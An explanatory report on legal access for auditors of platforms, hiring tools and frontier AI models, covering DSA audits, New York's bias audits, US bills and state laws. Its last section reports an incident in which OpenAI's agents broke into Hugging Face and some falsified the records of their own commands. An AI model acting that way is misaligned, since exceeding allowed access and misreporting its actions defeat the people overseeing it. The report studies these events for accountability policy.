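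### What the first audits tested

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of the first 19 audit reports, which came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the reports, about 180 pages in all: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. It covers three sets of provisions that are hard to check from documents alone and records the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions for each platform.

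| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works (Articles 27(3) and 38) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes over the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling (Article 28(2)) | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users state; those identified as minors see no ads | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
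| Target no ads using sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Found that advertisers cannot select such data | Relied on a contract that makes the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

A positive conclusion means that the platform complied throughout the audited period, but much of this evidence supports only a weaker claim. EY's comparison on YouTube is the best of the recommender tests because EY checked what the algorithm did. But YouTube's recommendations can change between visits even if the user changes nothing. To show that the options caused the change, EY would have needed a second account with the same history and unchanged settings. Finding the options on Facebook and Instagram shows only that they exist, which doesn't establish whether they have any effect.

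EY's statement about minors on YouTube depends on how often the system recognises them, but the report gives neither the method nor its accuracy. A system that recognised 95% of minors would still treat 50,000 in every million as adults. On Facebook, EY accepted Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" about a user's age, under which a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. Meta has some legal support for this, because the DSA does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. But EY's finding then supports only the claim that Meta applies its own definition.

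The evidence on sensitive data concerns which audiences advertisers can select. An advertiser that cannot select "people with diabetes" may still reach them if the delivery system learns who clicks on ads for glucose meters. Testing keywords or reading a contract would not detect this.

KPMG was the most candid about its limits. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones on evidence that was no better. This discourages auditors from admitting limits. It also seems hard to reconcile with the regulation, which allows a negative conclusion only when the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform broke the rule. An auditor that lacks evidence is supposed to explain why it cannot reach a conclusion.

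The study covers only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may describe better tests, and it leaves out X, whose auditor was unusually critical. But other reviews found similar problems with the audits. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms popular with influencers. Auditors had judged all eight compliant with the rule on disclosing commercial content, although they interpreted the rule differently and checked compliance with varying rigour. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

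Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audit reports and, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives examples of how little some tests involved. To check that Facebook confirms reports of illegal content, EY described inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a receipt followed. If EY tested only one case, the result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Accountants can reasonably defend testing a simple automatic control once, because it works the same way every time until someone changes it, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a recommender system that keeps learning from its users.

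EY also inspected internal documentation and code for YouTube's recommender and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. But in the same report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, saying that algorithms may be biased or may not work as intended. Holznagel points out that this is a reason to test them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

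EY's contract with Meta partly explains the weak tests. EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report leaves Meta to define ambiguous terms. Campaign groups had complained that when users switched off profiling on Facebook, the setting did not last. EY raised no objection, perhaps because it had never worked out what an effective choice required. The delegated regulation encourages reliance on the platform's definitions to some extent, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that auditors should take only metrics from the platform and interpret the law themselves.

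An auditor could learn more by behaving like a user. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who compared that explanation with TikTok's documents might have found nothing wrong.

One proposed audit of ads aimed at minors uses automated accounts that state ages of 14 to 17 or 18 to 25, share the same interests, and watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the minors' accounts do not see significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the adults' accounts do, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors. This rule would produce false accusations in small tests. Suppose 40% of the minors' ads match their interests by chance, compared with 50% for profiled adults. With 100 ads per group, the margin of error is almost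 14 points, so the difference would not be significant and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the platform profiles minors. A better test would give two groups of minors' accounts different viewing histories, show both the same videos, and check whether their ads differ.

### Auditors who decline to conclude

In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing systemic risks and giving data to researchers. KPMG left out six provisions in its audit of TikTok. The Commission was already investigating in each case, and the auditors reasoned that it might have important evidence they had not seen.

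*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) explains that this was the policy of the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The regulation does allow an auditor to withhold a conclusion if it cannot reach reasonable assurance. But any auditor may be missing evidence that someone else holds, and an investigation is also a good reason to doubt an algorithm and test it.

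FTI Consulting, which audited X, still reached negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks, the only negative conclusions any auditor gave on those duties in the first round. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but did not produce the assessment. These conclusions are about whether X followed the required process, and a missing document is decent evidence that it did not.

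X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, the unclear law and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence. But if a platform can replace a critical auditor with one whose policy is to give no conclusion on duties under investigation, future auditors have less reason to be critical.

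In the second-round results, published in late 2025, KPMG (2026) found that positive results had risen from 72% to 79% and negative ones had fallen from 11% to 6%. But Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 services with negative overall opinions, one with a positive opinion and one with a positive opinion with comments. These findings can both be right because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

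KPMG's figures are weak evidence that compliance improved. The positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100% each year, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. X's change of auditor would have improved the figures by removing negative conclusions, even if X had changed nothing else.

### What the Commission can demand itself

The Commission can get information directly from a platform, without relying on the hired auditors. Article 40(1) of the DSA lets it require the data needed to check compliance, and Article 40(3) lets it require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The national regulator in the platform's home country has the same powers.

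Article 67 lets the Commission request information from the platform and from others who may know about a suspected breach, including the platform's auditors. The Commission could therefore ask EY which accounts the "reasonable accuracy" finding on YouTube was based on, and how many of them YouTube had misclassified.

Under Article 69 the Commission can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, demand explanations of its algorithms and question its staff. Article 72 lets it order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to keep documents, and lets it appoint outside experts to help. In January 2025, for example, the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and for access to some of its commercial APIs, and ordered it to preserve documents about later changes.

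With these powers, the Commission could investigate LinkedIn's job recommendations much more thoroughly than an outsider could. It could use the logs to measure how past recommendations differed between men and women, run the recommender on paired profiles, and change one input at a time to find the cause of any difference. It could also check whether the version it tested was the one the public used.

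For ChatGPT, the DSA adds an express power to enter premises and question staff, which the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models lack. In practice the Commission can use this power only in the EU, and many of the relevant engineers are in California. The DSA is less clear about access to a model's weights, because it does not define "algorithm". The Commission could argue that the weights determine a language model's answers and so are part of the algorithm, while OpenAI could reply that the word means the code. The Commission may use the access only to enforce the DSA, so it also matters whether the DSA covers the chat function.

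A company can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, but only up to 1% for refusing an inspection. Daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover reduce the incentive to refuse, because a company that refused for a full year could pay about 6% of its annual turnover, including the fine.

### Data for researchers

A researcher who wants non-public data under Article 40(4) has to apply to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, data security and plans before it asks the platform for the data. The research must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or to assess how well the platform reduces them. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites.

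Data on searches and clicks could support a rate claim by showing how often people visit a news site when an overview appears and when it does not. The data would not prove that the overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. If Google had run an experiment that hid the overviews from some users at random, its results would be much better evidence, and the researcher could ask for them. The researcher could not make Google run a new experiment, because Article 40(4) gives access to data and normally no right to query a model.

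Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform, and researchers can invoke it without a regulator's approval. It suits social networks better than chatbots, since most ChatGPT conversations are private. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible because anyone can ask the same question, but OpenAI could respond that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it.

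The Commission has enforced this rule against X. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for failures on researcher access, a deceptive "blue checkmark" and an inadequate advertising database (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The failures on researcher access accounted for €40 million. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists them: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and barred them from collecting public data independently under its terms.

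Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings and X's companies brought three cases against the Commission in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X also submitted a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted on 16 July. In it, X promises free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape (automatically collect) public data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services had judged the audit measures, and therefore the plan, insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points in response.

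Researchers who get access may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They set up controlled accounts, recorded every post the platforms showed those accounts, and then requested the same posts through each platform's official research API.

Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, 17.7% to 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate for political content was roughly double. TikTok's API also returned only 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sent to users' browsers. Many of the missing fields on the two platforms recorded the platform's own decisions, such as whether it had labelled a post as AI-generated or reduced its reach. The experiment covered two recommendation feeds, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

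Gaps like these can badly distort an estimated rate. Suppose that half of all posts come from accounts too small for the API to include, and that 5% of those posts contain false voting information, compared with 1% of posts from larger accounts. The true rate is 3%, but a researcher using the API would find 1%, no matter how large the sample.

KPMG gave no conclusion on whether TikTok met its duty to share public data with researchers, because the Commission was investigating. KPMG had a right to inspect TikTok's systems and question its staff. Bekavac and Palmieri had no such right, but they produced figures because they collected the posts themselves and knew what the API should have returned.

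X's auditor could do the same by recording what X shows to a set of ordinary accounts and requesting those posts through the researchers' API. If the auditor checks only that X has an application form, a fee waiver and new terms, it could report full compliance even if half the posts were missing from the API.

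## Bias audits and impact assessments in US algorithmic accountability laws and bills

No US federal law specifically requires companies to check hiring software for bias. New York City and a few states have made their own rules, and members of Congress have proposed a national law four times since 2019. Most of these laws and bills use either a bias audit or an impact assessment. In a bias audit, an outsider calculates how much a tool's results differ between groups. In an impact assessment, the company studies its own system and writes a report, and the law determines how much of it others may read.

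A bias audit can support a rate claim about the people in the data. An impact assessment mainly supports process claims, such as the claim that the company tested for bias, because any figures in it are the company's own. Neither gives an outsider as much access to systems and staff as the EU's Digital Services Act gives a platform's auditor.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The employer is responsible for making sure the audit is done, but the tool's vendor can commission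 one and share it with customers. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

Under the city's rules, the auditor works mainly from historical data, which are records of the candidates the tool has assessed, with each candidate's sex, race or ethnicity, and result. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, and the published summary must explain why. The law does not entitle the auditor to query the tool, read its code or see its training data, so an auditor could complete the audit without using the tool.

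This is less of a weakness than it sounds. When Goyal and colleagues estimated gaps between groups, additional data helped much more than access to the model's internals. Records of real decisions also avoid two problems with API testing, because they involve no test queries for the provider to recognise and they come from the product that employers used. But the auditor gets these records from the employer or the vendor. If either left out a batch of records for rejected women, the law gives the auditor no special means of finding out.

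### The impact ratio

For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its candidates that the tool advances. The auditor then compares each group with the one that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

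Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool. However, federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so publishing 0.6 may lead to a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

Two tools with the same demographic parity gap can have different ratios. The hiring model that advanced 30% of the men's résumés and 24% of the women's has a gap of six points and a ratio of 0.8, exactly at the federal threshold. A more selective tool that advanced 8% of men and 2% of women would have the same gap but a ratio of 0.25.

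Like the gap, the ratio has a sampling error. Statisticians usually calculate it for the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀))

where p₁ and p₀ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of candidates. With 400 candidates in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.6 runs from about 0.50 to 0.72. With 40 in each group, it runs from 0.34 to 1.06, so the auditor could not rule out that the tool slightly favours women. Combined groups will often be this small at a single employer. The city's rules let the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

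### Why a correct ratio may say little about an employer

Several employers can rely on the same audit. An employer may use an audit based on other employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. But employers may configure the same tool differently. For example, one employer might set the tool to favour candidates with no gaps in their work history, which counts against more women than men, while another does not.

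| Data | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 410 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.93 |

B can publish the ratio of 0.93, which is correct for the pooled data. But a woman thinking of applying to B would have no way of knowing that B's version of the tool advances women at 40% of the men's rate.

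Another problem is that, for tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers seldom interview everyone in the top half, so this measure can hide a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if men have 80 of the 100 highest scores and the employer interviews only those 100 people, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

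The ratio also does not account for qualifications. Men might advance more often because more of them hold a required licence, or because the tool gives women lower scores than men with the same licence. Testing with paired résumés could distinguish these explanations, which is often impossible with historical records alone. A ratio of 1 could also hide discrimination if the women who applied were better qualified than the men.

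Finally, the vendor may have replaced the model since the audit. The audit therefore supports a claim about rates among past candidates, but it is weak evidence of how the employer's current tool will treat future ones.

### Compliance in New York

Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer that gets a bad ratio has a good reason to decide that the law does not apply, so published ratios are probably better than unpublished ones.

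The city has not found many violations either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. (One company could account for several instances, so this does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.)

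The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. When an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. To find out, the department would need the employer's records of how it screens candidates. The penalties may not worry a large employer much. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, which is probably less than an audit costs. Later violations carry fines of up to $1,500, although each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

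### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a federal bill that would require large companies to assess their own systems. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first version in 2019. It would have let each company decide whether to publish its assessment. The 2022 and 2023 versions added a public database and a requirement that companies send summary reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

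Wyden introduced the latest Senate version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in June 2025, and Clarke introduced the House version that September. The House bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), and the Senate bill was still in committee a month later. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes one first. The bill would apply to companies above certain sizes. One threshold in the House version is $50 million in average annual receipts, according to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

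The Senate text of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require a company to compare how its system performs in tests and in real use. The company would also have to check whether performance differs by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics, describe where its data came from, and explain any likely harms it decided not to correct. But it would have to do this only "to the extent possible", and could justify an omission by explaining, for example, that another company built the model or that demographic data was too sensitive to collect. An employer that uses someone else's model could therefore lawfully produce an assessment that leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know.

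| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The company | The full assessment and its documentation, which it must keep until three years after it stops using the system |
| The FTC | A summary before deployment and every year afterwards, with test methods, results, differences between groups, data sources and likely harms |
| The public | A database entry with the company, the type of decision, the data sources, the kinds of metrics and how to contest a decision, plus yearly statistics across all companies |

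The public entry would have to list the kinds of metrics but not the results, so a job applicant might learn that a company measures its selection rates without learning what they are.

The bill would give no one outside the company a right to query or inspect the model. It would require companies to consult outsiders where possible and mentions independent auditing as one way to do so, but each company would choose whom to consult and what to show them.

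It is less clear whether the FTC could obtain the full assessment. Section 4(c) says the Act does not require a company to disclose more than the summary. But Section 9 says the Act does not limit the FTC's authority under other laws, and the FTC can already demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. A company could argue that using this authority to obtain the full assessment would make Section 4(c) pointless. The FTC seems to have the better argument, since Section 4(c) could still protect companies that are not under investigation.

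The summaries would support process claims about what a company tested and when. They would also contain rate claims, but these would depend on the company's honesty unless the FTC checked them. The bill provides for at least 50 staff in a new technology bureau and 25 more in enforcement, who could investigate suspicious figures. The first summaries might be years away, because the FTC would have two years to write its regulations, which would take effect two years after that.

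### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado adopted a law in 2024 that relied on impact assessments, but repealed it before it took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. After xAI challenged the law in federal court, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to LawFuel. The attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, it removed the earlier law's duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with its requirements for impact assessments and reports to the attorney general.

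As of early December 2026, the statute replacing the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that xAI's challenge could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date on 20 November (*A view from DC*, 2026). The attorney general must adopt rules before that date. His office published a draft in August and a revised one in October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

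Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the developer of a hiring tool to give employers a description of its intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to tell them about updates likely to change the tool's results. Developers and employers must keep compliance records for three years, and the developer's records must include version identifiers and lists of changes. These records could support an identity claim, for instance that the version that rejected an applicant in March was the one an auditor tested in June.

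The law does not require anyone to measure bias. If the developer has never compared results for men and women, the attorney general cannot ask for the comparison. The law does state that both developers and employers can be liable under existing discrimination law, which still applies.

Information about an underlying general-purpose model may be even harder to get. Its maker counts as a developer only if it intended or marketed the model for such decisions, not if someone built the model into a hiring tool without its knowledge. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the hiring company to obtain the model company's documentation and pass it on. This requirement would achieve little if the model company never had to write any documentation.

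### What Colorado's attorney general can demand

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. The law makes a violation a deceptive trade practice, which allows him to use the investigative powers in the state's consumer protection act. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Powers of attorney general and district attorneys*, if he has reasonable cause to believe that someone has engaged in such a practice, he can require a written statement under oath, question people, and examine records, documents and "any property or sample thereof". He can also issue subpoenas. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Subpoenas*, a company that keeps the records in another state must either make them available in Colorado or pay for his staff to inspect them where they are.

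With these powers, the attorney general could obtain an employer's screening results and calculate an impact ratio for that employer alone, which Local Law 144 does not guarantee. He could also argue that a hosted model is "property" he may examine, because the consumer protection act defines property to include intangible property and services. A company would probably answer that examining a service does not include running thousands of queries on it, and could also raise trade secrecy. If he won that argument, he could support most of the claims that API access can support. Claims about how the model works internally would still require the weights or the developer's cooperation.

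Colorado's attorney general may not have the staff for many such investigations. The law gives his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it needs two-fifths of one full-time employee. Before suing, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks it can correct, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. His office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise would not bind future enforcement.

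### What applicants can learn

In Colorado, an employer must give a rejected applicant a description of the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. Under the August draft, the employer would also have to disclose any score behind the rejection. This could help the applicant establish what happened in their own case, but even a large collection of these notices could not be used to calculate a selection rate, because successful applicants do not receive them.

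California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, give more useful access. Zweifel-Keegan explains that people can ask what output the system produced about them, how it processed their information and how the business used the result. They can ask whatever the outcome, so a group could recruit successful and unsuccessful applicants and compare their results, though the volunteers would not be a random sample. The rules apply only where the business decides without meaningful human involvement, so they would not cover an employer whose recruiters genuinely review each recommendation.

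### Demands that need no new law

The FTC can investigate a model without the Algorithmic Accountability Act. When it looks into unfair or deceptive practices, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and can require documents, physical items, written answers and testimony. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient has relevant information, but not that it broke the law. It could therefore question both the company that sells a hiring tool and the company that supplies the tool's model. This avoids much of the difficulty European authorities face when a system uses someone else's model.

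The FTC could demand training records, past bias tests and staff testimony, which could support claims about process and help explain why the model behaves as it does. Because model weights are stored electronically, the FTC could argue that a demand for documents covers them. But the demand doesn't expressly give the FTC the right to run its own tests on the provider's servers. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

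People who sue can get similar access through discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. The federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side controls, if this is relevant and proportionate to the case. A rejected applicant usually has to present a plausible case before discovery. Even a modest test through an API can help with this, because an unexplained difference in results between paired résumés may persuade a judge to let the case continue.

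During discovery in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on virtual machines it provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers said that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the experts' work. OpenAI denied losing any evidence and blamed a change that the newspaper had requested. An auditor who works on the provider's computers should therefore keep an independent record where the rules allow it.

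A year later, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Training data can show whether the model was trained on an article, while conversations can show how often users received its text. By the rule of three, finding no copied text in a random sample of that size would imply a rate of at most about one in 7 million conversations during the period the sample covers. Outsiders could not establish this with test prompts, which do not reveal what real users ask. But evidence from discovery often stays confidential, so other auditors may never be able to check the result.

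## Access to frontier models in the United States: laws, proposals and voluntary agreements

A bias audit does not cover whether frontier models, the most capable AI models, could act against the company that runs them or help someone build a weapon. California and New York have passed laws about these risks, but neither law gives outsiders a right to test a model. Most of what independent evaluators have learned inside American AI companies comes from voluntary agreements with those companies.

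### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties fall on the developers among them with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

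All of this supports process claims, and the law sets penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an outsider who doubts a published test result has no right to repeat the test. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues report that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

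This reading is probably right but open to dispute. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions during a test of hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the exception does not apply. It would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could reasonably deny.

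New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too relies on published frameworks and incident reports and requires no outside audit. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

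The shorter deadline may matter less than it seems, because it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that OpenAI teams noticed related activity in late May and again in June, but the company did not work out what was happening until about a week after the attack on 11 July. A company with poor monitoring can take much longer than 72 hours to discover that it has an incident to report.

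### Federal access before release

A June 2026 federal executive order called for a framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order describes the framework as voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration has, in practice, created a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models may decide that refusing the government "voluntary" access is too risky.

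Two cases do not establish a general rule, and the order does not require a company to grant access before it can release a model. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to settle the question while the terms are secret. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Thirty days include 21 or 22 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Government testers could use that time to look for dangerous abilities, and any they found would give a lower bound on what the model can do. They could not confirm from a month's access to a test version alone that the company later released the same model. Others could use the test results to check the company's claims only if the government published them.

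### Bills that would compel deeper access

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. On request, a developer would have to supply the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying.

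With this material, government evaluators could fine-tune the model, study its activations and run as many tests as their computers allowed. They could also investigate whether particular training data caused a behaviour, which can seldom be determined from the weights alone. The material would be less useful for checking whether staff follow safety procedures, because it describes the model more than the company.

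The bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The largest developers could afford that, so the ban on deployment would probably do more to make them cooperate. Like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Goyal and colleagues also cite federal legislation that would require audits of frontier companies.

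In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would put evaluators inside AI companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. To give evaluators time to examine a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after building it before using it to help build the next one.

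David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a legal duty to give evaluators access would also end these companies' freedom to refuse it. The evaluators' independence would depend largely on who selected them and who could limit their questions.

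### The investigation at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much a company can decide when no law gives investigators access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sets out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

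| Term | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged |
| Model | No access to the internal model behind 95% of the agents |
| Payment | No fee, but roughly $400,000 of free API use |
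| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad terms of the engagement |

OpenAI planned only the first two days. The investigators' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. Their second report pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a much fuller set. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during that last visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, its conclusions could have been quite different.

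Three people could not have read all this evidence in six days, because each would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day, as well as thousands of messages. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Jackson and Ford add that one of the models doing this work was OpenAI's Sol, which had been involved in the incident.

The investigators also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. In some places the transcript listed a different command from the one the agent had run. So even if a company hands over its logs honestly, an auditor may need a separate record, such as a network log, to confirm what a model did.

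This evidence was enough to show that something existed and to estimate some rates roughly. For example, in a random sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent, which gives an estimate of 30% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 49%).

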